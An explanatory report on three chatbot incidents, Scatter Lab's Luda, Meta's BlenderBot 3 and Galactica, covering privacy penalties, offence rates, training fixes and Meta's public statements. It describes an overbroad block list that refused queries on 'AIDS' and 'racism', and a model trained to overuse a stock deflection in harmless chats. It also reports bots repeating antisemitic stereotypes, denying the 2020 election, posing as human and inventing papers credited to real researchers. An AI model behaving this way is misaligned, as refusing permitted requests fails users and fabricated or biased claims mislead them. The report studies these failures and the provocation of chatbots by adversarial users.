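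The central question was whether users had consented. The apps' privacy policies mentioned "new service development", and Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement. The commission decided that nobody could have foreseen a chatbot from those words, so the company had used the messages beyond the purpose it collected them for. The commission also found that the company had made no attempt to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses before training the model, as Jo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* ("Iruda" is another spelling of Luda). The law firm Shin & Kim, in *개인정보보호위원회의 '이루다' 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021), adds that the commission objected to Scatter Lab sharing sentences from the store of replies without pseudonymising them.

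Other violations had little to do with how the bot talked. Scatter Lab had kept the data of people who had closed their accounts and processed information about users' sex lives without separate consent. It had collected data on children under 14 without their parents' agreement: 48,000 through Text At, 120,000 through Science of Love and 39,000 through Luda, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). From October 2019 to January 2021, it had left 1,431 KakaoTalk messages publicly available on GitHub, including 22 first names and 34 locations.

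The commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said even the experts had disagreed about the case. None of the eight violations concerned Luda's remarks about minorities, which the privacy law did not cover. Some politicians and campaigners used the episode to call for an anti-discrimination law, and one professor told Vice that such a law could hold developers responsible for abuse of this kind.

App users also filed a class action. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled on it on 12 June 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the case as under appeal.

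### Luda 2.0

Scatter Lab rebuilt the bot. By August 2021 it said it had erased the old databases, and it was again asking Science of Love users for permission to use their chats. Three people checked each item of data for discrimination, using guidelines drawn from government advice and research on AI ethics. Kim Jong-yoon said the new Luda would use only "completely new sentences". In his example, the bot might learn from "I'm still doing this" and say "I'm working hard" instead.

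The new version generated its replies instead of choosing them from a store. Yoon describes its model, Luda Gen 1, as having 2.3 billion parameters, against 130 million for the reply-selection model it replaced. It took in up to 30 turns of conversation, the time, and a profile. Removing the store of replies closes the most direct route by which a private message could reach a stranger, though a generative model can still reproduce passages from its training data. Generating replies also makes the bot harder to control, as Yoon points out, so the developer has to fine-tune the model for safety.

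Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI* describes two further changes. Scatter Lab trained the new model on data without gender or age information, hoping to reduce bias. Removing those labels would leave hostile sentences in the data, so the human checking probably mattered more. The company also added a safety classifier to catch sexual, aggressive or biased messages from users. When it flags one, Luda changes the subject or gives a prepared answer. A user who attacks a minority might get "Isn't that a prejudice?" This protects the bot against people like the forum users who harassed it in 2020. The classifier would find nothing to flag in a polite question about lesbians, so the answer would still depend on what the main model had learned.

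Luda 2.0 moved from Facebook to Nutty, a messenger app, according to 요즘IT's interview with Scatter Lab's technology chief, *황성구 스캐터랩 CTO*. Asia Economy reported that users chatted with it for an average of about 16 minutes a day and that Scatter Lab's companion bots had reached 2 million users. These figures measure popularity, and the first Luda was popular too. Comparing how often the two bots gave offensive replies to the same questions would be a better measure of safety. Even that would not show which change caused any difference, because Scatter Lab changed the type of model, the training data and the checks on users' messages together.

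## BlenderBot 3, August 2022

Meta's BlenderBot 3 had a generative model and a safety classifier when it opened on Friday 5 August 2022. Scatter Lab had given Luda both only after suspending the first version. Meta had released a BlenderBot every year since 2020 as a research project. This one came with its code, its training data and a public website, blenderbot.ai, where adults in the United States could chat with it. By Sunday, users were posting offensive replies from the chatbot.

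### What Meta had added to the base model

OPT-175B, the base model behind BlenderBot 3, was 58 times the size of BlenderBot 2. According to the project page, Shuster and colleagues fine-tuned it partly on the datasets from the first two BlenderBots, in which paid workers chatted in character or talked about things they had looked up. They added more than 20,000 new conversations covering over 1,000 skills, in which people told a bot what it had got wrong. They also used dialogues about recovering after giving offence and conversations in which workers had tried to provoke a chatbot. Meta had therefore trained the bot on the results of a kind of red-teaming before releasing it to the public.

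BlenderBot 3 used one model for several jobs in turn, with a marker in the input to indicate each job. Suppose a user in Denver writes, "My dog is ill again. Can you recommend a vet?" The model searches the web for a useful passage, then decides whether to consult its long-term memory, a list of short notes from earlier chat, such as "I have an old beagle". It writes a reply based on the passage and the note, and stores a new note about the sick dog. Users could look up the search results and notes behind a reply.

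The safety classifier and the keyword list ran outside the model, and when either was triggered, the bot sent a canned reply that changed the subject. Meta AI (2022) acknowledged that a bot that keeps avoiding sensitive topics can seem off-topic or dull.

Human judges gave BlenderBot 3 an overall rating 31 percent higher than BlenderBot 2's and found it factually wrong 47 percent less often. Its answers to topical questions were more up to date than GPT-3's 82 percent of the time, which is unsurprising because GPT-3 could not search the web.

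### The first weekend

Many of the examples in the press came from Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter who posted screenshots on Twitter. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reports that the bot told him Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich" and that Donald Trump was still president. It also gave conflicting opinions of Trump and called Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, the world's greatest president. Other users reported that it claimed to be a Christian, asked for offensive jokes and did not seem to know it was a chatbot. *It is painful to see some of these offensive responses* (Meyer, 2022) mentions the bot's claim that American rabbis had called for a "final solution" in 1940. The bot had also introduced itself as a plumber.

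These replies probably had different causes. The remark about wealthy Jews contains no slur and is phrased as a statistic, so a keyword list would not catch it, and a classifier trained mostly on insults could easily miss it. The remark resembles Luda's reply about lesbians in this respect. The bot may have taken it from a web page or from OPT-175B's training text.

The bot's claim that Trump was still president could have come from outdated text. Much of the web text about "the president" dates from his first term, and a model that skipped the search or found an old page would repeat it. But Meyer also reported that the bot denied Trump had lost the 2020 election. Outdated text explains that less well, because the denial would have to come from a source that disputed the result.

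BlenderBot 3's claim to be a Christian plumber came from its fine-tuning. In the older datasets, workers had played characters with jobs, families and religions, and Xu and colleagues confirm that they intended the bot to play a human character. A base model might have made the same claim, but Meta had trained this bot on examples of such claims.

The bot also called Mark Zuckerberg "a good businessman" in one chat and "too creepy and manipulative" in another. Meyer joked that it depended on who was asking. He may have been right, because each reply depended on the user's wording and the search results, and nothing in the bot's design kept its opinions consistent.

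BlenderBot 3 was described as a program that learns from its conversations, but Meta planned to do this in rounds, by collecting conversations, training a new version and then putting that version online. The first reports of offensive replies came within three days of launch, so the replies most likely came from the model as Meta had released it, and not from users teaching it, as people had said of Tay. The long-term memory could carry something a user had said into later replies to that user, but it did not retrain the model.

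### Meta keeps the demo open

Joelle Pineau defended the demo in a note on 8 August, which Meta added to its launch post the next day. She wrote that Meta had collected 70,000 conversations, and that users had flagged 0.11 percent of the bot's replies as inappropriate, 1.36 percent as nonsensical and 1 percent as off-topic.

Meta could reasonably claim that it had warned people. It said at launch that the bot could "still make rude or offensive comments", and a banner reminded users throughout the chat that the model had problems. BlenderBot 3 also replied in a private chat window, whereas Tay had posted to a public Twitter feed. Above all, Meta's researchers had opened the demo to collect failures, because paid testers do not behave like the public, and closing it after three days would have defeated the purpose.

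Meyer compared the decision with Microsoft's quick removal of Tay and said companies now treated such replies as necessary for training. He thought this was "actually fair enough", since Meta was testing the bot and had not put it into a product. He objected that Meta had limited the test to the United States, which could leave later versions with an American bias. He also suspected that the limit spared Meta trouble in countries such as Germany, where the law is much harsher on Holocaust denial.

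The AI Incident Database has only three reports on the case (*Incident 278*), a tweet by Horwitz and articles by Hearing and Meyer, compared with 28 on Tay. People submit the reports, so the counts are only a rough guide to press attention. None of the three mentions a closure, because Meta had not closed the demo.

The demo stayed online for months after the coverage ended. Xu and colleagues analyzed 227,637 conversations collected up to 17 November 2022, the day Meta took Galactica offline. BlenderBot 3 kept running after that, and the full dataset has more than 353,000 conversations. Before publishing in June 2023, Xu and colleagues also tested a successor, BlenderBot 3x, on the public site.

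Meta does not seem to have announced when or why blenderbot.ai closed. Its launch post had no closing notice in April 2024, and the project page still listed the live demo as available in September 2025, though the page may just not have been updated. Meta may have closed the site because the researchers had the data they needed. There is no evidence that it ended access because of what the bot said, so the case does not count as a withdrawal. Closing the site also would not have taken the model out of circulation, because anyone could download the versions with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, and researchers could apply for the largest.

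### How often the bot gave offence

The 227,637 conversations contain about 2.76 million replies from the bot, an average of 12 per conversation. Users could give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down opened a list of reasons that included "inappropriate". Meta also hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to judge a sample of about 13,000 messages from both users and the bot. Three crowdworkers judged each message, and Meta used the majority judgment.

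| | All conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot replies that users flagged as inappropriate | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Bot replies that crowdworkers found inappropriate | 1.1% | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| Users' messages that crowdworkers found inappropriate | 10.3% | 4.8% | 23.0% |

Xu and colleagues report a rate of 2.4 percent for adversarial conversations in their introduction and table, but 2.2 percent in a later passage. Both figures are consistent with the overall rate of 1.1 percent.

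For every 100,000 BlenderBot 3 replies, users flagged about 100 as inappropriate, while the crowdworkers' rate implies about 1,100. When crowdworkers reread the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate, they rated 45.8 percent of them good. At most 54 of the 100 flagged replies were therefore among the 1,100, so users caught no more than about one in twenty of the replies that crowdworkers would have called inappropriate.

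Feedback was optional, and only 31 percent of users ever clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Users who coaxed a slur out of the chatbot may have been more inclined to take a screenshot than to report it. Others may have been offended and closed the page.

The share of inappropriate replies that users missed varied with the kind of conversation. Crowdworkers found such replies four times as often in adversarial conversations as in standard ones, yet users' flag rate was about 0.10 percent in both. The true rate was about six times the flag rate in standard conversations and 23 times in adversarial ones, so multiplying flags by eleven would not give a reliable estimate. Two chatbots with the same flag rate could therefore differ fourfold in how often they replied inappropriately, and a fall in the flag rate might reflect only a change in who was using the chatbot.

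Pineau's 0.11 percent and the 0.16 percent in Meta's launch post both measure the share of replies that users flagged. They suggest one offensive reply in every 600 to 900, compared with about one in 90 by the crowdworkers' count. Neither flag rate is comparable to a figure from another company that had paid testers or a classifier read the replies.

Crowdworkers read roughly 6,000 of the bot's replies and rated about 70 of them, or 1.1 percent, inappropriate. Another sample could easily have given 0.9 or 1.3 percent. The data also leave out conversations that users chose not to share, and the "inappropriate" label doesn't distinguish a rude joke from a remark about rabbis and genocide.

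Even so, 1.1 percent of 2.76 million replies is about 30,000 inappropriate replies in 15 weeks, and journalists needed only a few of them. With enough users, a bot can produce a steady supply of damaging screenshots even if 99 percent of its replies are inoffensive.

Offensive replies were a small part of what the crowdworkers disliked. They rated 16.9 percent of the bot's replies bad, mostly because the bot ignored what the user had just said (6.4 percent) or made no sense (6.0 percent). Their list of faults did not include false statements, so a fluent claim that Trump was still president might have passed as good. These figures are therefore almost no help in estimating how often BlenderBot 3 was wrong.

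### Hostile users, and how the press attracted more of them

Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5 percent of its messages, which means at least two flags in a chat of average length, about 23 messages. They counted 60,128 adversarial conversations, or 26 percent, which they round up to 30 percent in their introduction. Lowering the cut-off, which they describe as "relatively arbitrary", to 2 percent raises the share to 42 percent, and lowering it to 1 percent raises it to 47 percent. The rule can also mislabel conversations, because the classifier may have flagged the bot's messages rather than the user's, or those of a polite user on a touchy subject.

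Under the 5 percent rule, adversarial conversations contained 29 percent of the bot's replies and about 62 percent of the inappropriate ones. Xu and colleagues concluded that users who goaded the bot or were abusive themselves caused most of the problem. That is broadly right, but more than 11,000 inappropriate replies came in conversations that the researchers classed as standard. Under the stricter thresholds, the rate of inappropriate replies in standard conversations falls to about 0.3 percent.

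The users were much ruder than the bot. Crowdworkers judged 10.3 percent of the users' messages inappropriate, about nine times the bot's rate, and rated 66.3 percent of them good, compared with 83.1 percent of the bot's. This isn't a fair comparison of conversational skill, because people testing a chatbot don't have to be polite or stay on topic, but it shows why Meta could not simply train the bot to copy its users.

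Before the launch, Meta ran a small trial with users recruited through advertisements. They set off the safety classifier less often than the public later did, and talked much less about divisive politics or Meta. After the articles and tweets of August, many visitors came to discuss those subjects. Stories about a chatbot's failures attract people who want to see it fail, which raises the failure rate even though the model has not changed.

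The design of a site also affects how people behave on it. Xu and colleagues mention that most users behaved well in LIGHT, an earlier system where they played characters in a game and earned a score for how well they played them. The researchers also found that giving BlenderBot a friendly cartoon face could encourage friendlier conversation. An offence rate measured in public therefore depends on the audience and the setting as well as the model.

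### BlenderBot 3 against its own base model

Meta also tested the model in the laboratory without the classifier or the keyword list, and reported that it was about as safe as BlenderBot 2 and safer than OPT-175B, its base model. Since fine-tuning was the main difference between BlenderBot 3 and OPT-175B, the comparison suggests that it made the model safer, although the launch post did not say by how much.

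The choice of base model also mattered. Xu and colleagues later fine-tuned two models from Llama, a newer family of base models from Meta, on the same data as BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers rated 72.3 percent of the 30-billion-parameter model's replies good and 75.8 percent of the 65-billion-parameter model's, against 85.3 percent for BlenderBot 3. Both Llama models were smaller than OPT-175B, BlenderBot 3's base model, but the researchers also pointed out that OPT-175B had been trained on a large collection of Reddit discussions, while Llama's training text did not focus on dialogue. The Llama versions gave slightly fewer inappropriate replies and far more nonsensical ones, though the number of inappropriate replies in each test was very small.

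### Learning from people who want the bot to fail

The project's larger aim was a chatbot that improved by talking to the public, as Microsoft had advertised with Tay. Such a chatbot would need some protection against users who rated good replies as bad and bad ones as good.

Meta researchers led by Da Ju developed methods that remove suspicious feedback or give it less weight in training. Meta AI reported that one method, which uses each user's behaviour across conversations to estimate which users are trustworthy, improved learning compared with standard training.

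Xu and colleagues applied a method of this kind to the demo's data. They trained a model on part of the data and had it predict the labels in the rest. If, for example, the model disagrees with one of a user's 20 ratings, the user may have made a mistake or the model may be wrong. If it disagrees with 15 of the 20, the user is probably hostile or careless, and the researchers drop everything that person contributed. Because the model learns from the same mixture of honest and hostile ratings, its judgment is likely to get worse as the hostile share grows. The method may also remove honest users with unusual views.

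A reward model trained on 94,428 clicks from the public agreed with crowdworkers about whether a reply was good 80.7 percent of the time, and filtering the clicks raised this only to 82.0 percent. One likely reason for the small gain is that the clicks contained less sabotage than the researchers had prepared for. People who typed abuse often still rated the replies sincerely.

Paid labels were far more useful than the public's clicks. A reward model trained on fewer than 2,000 crowdworker judgments and no clicks reached 82.5 percent, better than one trained on all 94,428 clicks. The full set of about 23,000 judgments raised the score to 88.8 percent, and adding the filtered clicks raised it only to 89.2. The test somewhat favoured the paid labels, since crowdworkers had also set the right answers, but the result was still sobering for a project that hoped to learn from free feedback.

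### BlenderBot 3x

In 2023 Xu and colleagues trained BlenderBot 3x, a new full-size version with the same base model, using BlenderBot 3's replies from the demo. They rated the replies with a reward model and an updated safety classifier. The researchers left out replies with uncertain ratings and discarded good examples from users whose conversations had turned unsafe.

Discouraging a bad reply takes a special penalty, because ordinary training can only make a text more likely. The launch post had promoted a method called Director, in which the language model and a built-in classifier must agree on each word. For BlenderBot 3x the researchers used another, the Cringe loss. At each word of a bad reply, the method draws an alternative from the other words that the model itself considers likely, and penalises the model according to how much it prefers the bad word:

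$$\text{penalty} = \ln\left(1 + \frac{p_{\text{bad}}}{p_{\text{alternative}}}\right)$$

In the Eastfield example, the model gave "thieves" a probability of 9 percent, "lazy" 7 percent and "lovely" 1 percent. If a bad reply contains "thieves" and the method draws "lovely" as the alternative, the penalty is ln 10, about 2.3, and training pushes the model strongly towards "lovely". But the method draws words in proportion to their probability, so it will pick "lazy" about seven times as often. The penalty is then only about 0.83, and training moves the model from one insult towards another, so the model has to learn the better alternative from the good replies.

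BlenderBot 3x learned from fixed batches of labelled replies rather than by reinforcement learning, so its method was not RLHF. It was similar, though, because the researchers repeated the process three times, and each round included new replies that the improved model had written and the reward model had evaluated. They acknowledge that such methods can count as simple forms of reinforcement learning.

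Crowdworkers rated 85.3 percent of BlenderBot 3's replies good. That share rose to 88.7 percent after the first round, 90.9 after the second and 94.4 after the third, while the share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3 to 0.4 percent. The researchers had chosen the 213 test conversations because their contexts were safe, so the test shows only that BlenderBot 3x gave polite users better replies. The fall in inappropriate replies amounts to a handful of messages.

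The researchers also put the new model on the public site for 957 conversations. Users liked 3.47 percent of its replies, compared with 2.12 percent of the old model's, and flagged 0.07 percent as inappropriate, compared with 0.15 percent. They also marked slightly more of the new model's replies as nonsensical. Both models ran with the updated safety classifier, so the old one was already safer than it had been in August 2022. Flag rates are an imperfect measure, and these come from few conversations.

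### Training the bot when to decline

Xu and colleagues tested whether general feedback also made the bot safer, using the version with 3 billion parameters, which takes less computing power to retrain. They sorted contexts from the demo into four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the classifier had found nothing unsafe in the conversation. At the hardest, it had flagged at least 5 percent of the messages, and the reward model had also given the bot's original reply a low score. Each retrained model then wrote new replies, with no classifier filtering them.

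| Training of the small model | Replies rated good by the reward model | Safe replies, easiest level | Safe replies, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 | 83.3% | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| General feedback | 90.4% | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| General feedback, with unsafe replies as bad examples | 71.3% | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| General feedback, with one stock reply to unsafe messages | 39.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
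| General feedback, with varied stock replies and examples of when not to use them | 90.4% | 100% | 99.6% |

General feedback made the bot better at conversation but no safer. In the hardest conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2 to 59.8 percent. The researchers suggest that the reward model scored replies on many qualities besides safety, and that some of the replies it approved may have been unsafe. The demo data make the first explanation plausible. Only about one in fifteen of the replies that crowdworkers disliked was inappropriate, so a model trained on their preferences mostly learned to make sense.

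Giving the model unsafe replies as examples of what to avoid did not work either. The model often produced incoherent text, probably because it had too few examples of what to write instead.

Giving the model one stock reply for every unsafe message solved the safety problem, but the model also started using that reply in harmless conversations, and the share of its replies rated good fell to 39.7 percent. The researchers then varied the reply by inserting the subject of the user's message, so that it might begin "Talking about Eastfield in this context seems to be a sensitive subject". They also added harmless conversations in which the stock reply counted as a bad example. With both changes, the model gave safe replies 99.6 percent of the time in the hardest conversations and was as good in ordinary ones as the model trained on general feedback alone.

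A classifier did this scoring, and no person read the replies for safety. The same updated classifier had picked out the unsafe examples for training, so the model had in effect learned to avoid whatever that classifier would flag. A remark that the classifier could not recognise as offensive, such as a stereotype in the form of a statistic, would count as safe both before and after the training. A stock reply almost always passes. The 99.6 percent mostly measures how reliably the small model changed the subject when the classifier would otherwise have flagged its reply.

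## Galactica, November 2022

Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists, on Tuesday 15 November 2022, while BlenderBot 3 was still online. The team behind Galactica also ran Papers with Code, a website Meta had bought in 2019 that matches machine learning papers with their code. Visitors to the demo could type a prompt and get a literature review, an encyclopedia-style article, lecture notes or an answer to a question, according to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022). Meta took the demo down that Thursday.

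### A model trained on papers

The largest version of Galactica had 120 billion parameters, about two-thirds as many as OPT-175B, the base model behind BlenderBot 3. Its training text contained 106 billion tokens, according to *Galactica*, the paper Ross Taylor and eight colleagues published with the model. About 48 million scientific papers supplied 83 percent of those tokens, and most of the rest was code, reference works and scientific databases. Only 1 percent came from a general web crawl.

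The researchers put special markers in the training text around material that doesn't read like ordinary prose, such as protein sequences and chemical formulas. They also marked each citation, putting the cited paper's title and first author's surname between an opening and a closing marker. A sentence about neural networks might contain "Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter" between the two. After training on many of these, the model would write a reference after any opening marker.

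Galactica generated references one token at a time, like the rest of its text, and was not restricted to a list of existing papers. The researchers tested identifying each paper by its title and by a code number. Titles produced more accurate citations but made the smaller models more likely to invent references. The team chose titles and noted the trade-off.

Taylor later called Galactica a base model, which is nearly right. He and his colleagues had mixed 1.3 million prompts into the training text, many of them existing test questions with their answers, like those used to fine-tune FLAN and T0. The prompts made up 0.3 percent of the tokens. About three-quarters of those tokens concerned the properties of chemicals, and dialogue accounted for roughly one token in 20,000 of the whole collection. The researchers' list of prompt types includes question answering and summarising, but not declining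 a request or correcting a false premise. They wrote that instruction tuning would probably be a useful next step, and that they had not compared it with their own method.

### What the researchers' own tests had shown

Taylor and his colleagues tested whether Galactica could name the right paper, and compared it with search systems that look for matches in an index.

| Test | Cases | Galactica (largest version) | Best search system |
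|---|---|---|---|
| Name the paper that introduced a machine learning method or dataset | 644 | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| Name the paper that introduced a concept from another field | 110 | 69.1% | 17.3% |
| Supply the reference at a given point in a real paper | 1,869 | 36.6% | 8.2% |

The researchers presented these results as a success, and Galactica did beat the search systems easily. But a search system that misses still returns a real paper, because it can only pick from its index. Galactica could miss by naming the wrong paper or by inventing a title, and the accuracy figures don't separate the two. The third test is the closest to what a scientist would want from a writing tool. At 36.6 percent accuracy, about 11 of a paper's 30 references would match the original author's choices. Some of the other 19 might be good alternatives, so the true error rate was probably lower than 63 percent,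 but the figures don't show how many of the 19 would be invented.

TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. In its multiple-choice form, the largest Galactica model picked the true answer 26 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for OPT-175B. The smallest Galactica model, with about a thousandth of the parameters, scored 19 percent. Galactica's researchers called the results low in absolute terms. They also concluded, against their own approach, that poor training text can't be the only reason language models repeat falsehoods if a model trained on carefully chosen text still does badly.

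Galactica showed less bias than OPT-175B on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences. An unbiased model would score 50 percent, while Galactica scored 60.5 percent and OPT-175B scored 69.5 percent. On a separate test, Galactica continued toxic prompts with less toxic text than the other models did. On a test of scientific knowledge, it wrote 68 percent of 434 well-known equations correctly, compared with 9 percent for OPT-175B.

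Meta had some evidence that Galactica was better informed and less offensive than existing language models, and clear evidence that it got many references wrong. The researchers wrote that developers needed some assurance that a model's output was factual, and that building a layer to provide it was "critical for production applications", but Meta put the demo online without one.

### Two days or three

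Accounts disagree about how long the demo lasted. Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense* gives two days. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* gives three, as does an MIT Technology Review article excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*. Both counts describe the same period. According to Vice, the demo closed early on Thursday 17 November, so it was up for about two days, spanning three calendar dates. The MIT Technology Review article appeared on Friday, which may have encouraged the longer count.

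In a statement on Twitter, Meta thanked people for their feedback and said it had "paused the demo for now", but the pause became permanent. The model's parameters, or weights, stayed available for download. The largest version needed a server with several expensive chips, so most people lost access when the website closed, but researchers and anyone determined to produce fake text could still run it if they had the hardware. The withdrawal was less complete than Microsoft's removal of Tay.

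### Papers that nobody wrote

Some of the most damaging examples were fabricated references. Vice reported that Galactica credited real researchers with papers that did not exist and linked to non-existent code repositories.

The citation format helps explain why the names were real. In the training text, an established researcher's surname followed many titles on the same subject. A plausible new title on that subject, followed by that surname, fits the pattern well whether or not the paper exists.

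Taylor later blamed a setting in the demo. In Lambert's *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, a podcast interview, he said that the team had raised the "temperature" to 0.7 to get better prose, at the expense of accurate citations. Temperature controls how often a program picks something other than the model's most likely next token. If the model gives token *i* the probability *p*, the program draws it with probability

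$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature. At 1 the program follows the model's own probabilities, and close to 0 it always takes the likeliest token. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a real title has six points at which the model gives the right word 80 percent and a single wrong word 20 percent. Near zero, the program writes the real title every time. At 0.7 it picks the right word 88 percent of the time at each point, and gets all six right only 46 percent of the time. More than half of the references would then contain at least one wrong word, and many of those would be titles of nothing. In ordinary prose the same variation does little harm, since a sentence can usually go on in several acceptable ways.

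The temperature setting probably did make the problem worse, but it can't be the whole explanation. The model had already missed nearly two-thirds of the references in the hardest of the researchers' tests, presumably at a lower temperature. For those tests, the team had also built an index of all the references in its collection. Checking each generated title against that index would have caught many of the invented references before a user saw them, though connecting the index to the demo would have taken work from an already overstretched team.

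### False articles

Another widely shared example was an encyclopedia-style entry on a made-up research paper called "The benefits of eating crushed glass". MIT Technology Review found that Galactica also wrote about the history of bears in space as readily as about the speed of light. In these cases the user supplied an absurd premise and the model wrote an article about it. Lambert pointed out that Galactica could not write a poem when a user asked for one, but did well when the request looked like a document heading. That is typical of a base model, since an article usually follows a heading.

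Gizmodo reported that when a user asked about linguistic prejudice, Galactica wrote that Black people "don't have a language of their own" and that immigrants speak only the language of the country they are moving to. Scholarly texts on the subject have to describe prejudiced beliefs, and the model may have repeated such beliefs without the surrounding text that called them false.

Experts also tried it on subjects they knew. Michael Black, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, wrote that "in all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models, got a biography of himself that he judged 85 percent false. Two researchers writing in The Conversation asked for explanations of technical concepts from their own fields, and Galactica used the right vocabulary but mixed up the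 details of related algorithms. The researchers argued that if only an expert can check an explanation, the tool is useless for explaining things to anyone else. These reports came from people who had reason to look for faults, and nobody counted errors over a fair sample of prompts, but the experts were asking the sort of question that Meta had invited.

### The filter that blocked "AIDS"

The demo blocked some queries, although Taylor later wrote that the team had released the model "without checks". Vice reported that Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, got no results for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS". The magazine attributed this to automated filters, and Taylor confirmed to Lambert that the team had used a block list. Taylor complained that such lists offend people whether they block too much or too little, because a word that is offensive in one context is harmless in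 another.

He is right about the dilemma, but this list was badly suited to a tool for science. AIDS is a large field of medical research, and a student looking for a summary of it got an empty page. The list didn't block the crushed-glass article because all its words are ordinary. Microsoft's topic blocks for Zo had failed in the same two ways. On CrowS-Pairs, Galactica's most stereotyped category was sexual orientation, where it scored 77.4 percent, so the team may have had reason to worry about what it would write on queer theory. But its most common fault was producing false statements in a scholarly tone, which a list of forbidden words can't detect.

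### The dispute over misuse

Black objected that passages from Galactica would end up in real submissions, where reviewers would struggle to spot them. He expected researchers to be cited for papers they had never written, and other authors to copy those citations into their own work. He called this an era of "deep scientific fakes", according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), and thought a warning about made-up content would not prevent it. The linguist Emily Bender made a more basic objection, that a language model has information about which words go together but no access to truth.

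Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Galactica was a demo and a convenience, like driving assistance in a car. He wrote that real articles would still contain new and interesting science, including some written with Galactica's help. When the demo closed, he tweeted that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

The charge of misuse is fair for the space bears and the crushed glass, but not for Black, Marcus or the pair in The Conversation, who typed in ordinary requests and got wrong answers. The comparison with driving is also weak, because a driver can see the car drift out of its lane, while somebody who asks for a summary of an unfamiliar subject can't yet judge it. An invented reference is easier to catch, since anyone can look up the title. LeCun had also made it harder to call Galactica a mere aid by tweeting on launch day that a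 user could type a text and get "a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". The statistician Andrew Gelman, who liked the demo and wanted it back, quoted both tweets in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism*, a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, and objected to LeCun's blaming critics for a decision that Meta had made.

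Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, commented on the quarrel a week later in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022). He praised the research and asked people to be less vicious towards the researchers, but he would have preferred a fuller assessment of benefits and harms before the demo, perhaps through trials with limited access. He also pointed out that a model can do well in training while making up facts, and thought better accuracy would need a different training objective or model design.

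LeCun argued that people had been predicting floods of machine-written misinformation for years without seeing one, and his critics could not easily answer this at the time. The demo ran for two days, too short a time to show whether Black's forecast was right. The Decoder added that scientists might turn instead to general language models, which could be less accurate than Galactica, and later, tuned assistants did give fabricated references in their answers.

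### Taylor's account

Taylor, who had led the research, gave his account in November 2023 in a statement that Willison reposted. Eight people had built Galactica, which Taylor estimated was a tenth of the usual number for such a project. They had foreseen the criticisms but "lost sight of the obvious" under the workload. The team released the demo partly to learn what scientists would ask a language model, since their queries would be useful for instruction tuning and RLHF. Journalists asked it about other subjects instead, which he admitted the team should have expected.

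Meta had also run its BlenderBot 3 demo to collect data, but with a fine-tuned model and a safety classifier. The Galactica team wanted to collect data from a public demo of the untuned model and tune it afterwards.

In the interview with Lambert, Taylor added that the team had been racing. Language models were not yet a priority at Meta, and the group wanted to be first, though he thought OpenAI had perhaps 200 people working on them. Releasing a demo prematurely looked like a quick way to catch up. He now thinks the team took much more risk than it should have, but that the criticism was "obviously overblown". Lambert agrees about the criticism.

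Taylor also doubted that a better model or RLHF would have saved the demo, because people still associated Meta with the 2016 American election. Ng had similarly argued that a more trusted company would have had more leeway, citing the mild reaction when Stability AI released an image generator with few safeguards. Distrust of Meta probably made the reaction harsher, but it can't explain why the company's BlenderBot 3 survived its own scandal.

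### How far the claims were to blame

People at Meta have given different reasons for closing the demo. LeCun told CNET that the team was "so distraught by the vitriol on Twitter". Joelle Pineau, who had defended BlenderBot 3 in August, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that the company wanted to make sure nobody was misled into using it. Taylor told Lambert that he wasn't sure he could discuss the true reasons, which he said would astonish people, so the public explanations may be incomplete.

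Pineau thought the main problem was that "the gap between the expectation, and where the research was, was too big". She described a low-key release of a research project that was never meant to write anybody's papers. Her account is hard to reconcile with Meta's publicity at the time, which gave users reasons to expect a product. On the website, Meta called Galactica "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe", and LeCun promised a whole paper in his tweet. A spokesperson told CNET that there were "no product plans", but Taylor recalled an agreement to build Galactica into Overleaf, a website where scientists write papers together, as a writing assistant. TechTalks' *Three key takeaways from Meta's Galactica AI* (2022) also put the presentation first among the project's lessons.

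The contrast with BlenderBot 3 supports this reading. Both demos produced offensive and false text, and both carried warnings. But Meta had presented BlenderBot 3 as an experiment that would go wrong in public, so its bad replies could be treated as results, while Galactica's bad answers contradicted its advertising. Galactica's site carried both the warning that its text could sound confident and be wrong and the promise of a new way into human knowledge.

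Meta's presentation was only partly to blame, because Galactica would still have invented papers after a more modest launch. Inventing references is one of the most serious faults a tool that writes them could have. If Galactica had cited only real papers, critics would have had mostly silly prompts and subtle errors to point to, and LeCun's complaint about misuse would have been much more persuasive. Most likely, the model's faults made the criticism accurate, and Meta's claims turned those faults into a two-day scandal instead of a list of known limitations in a paper.

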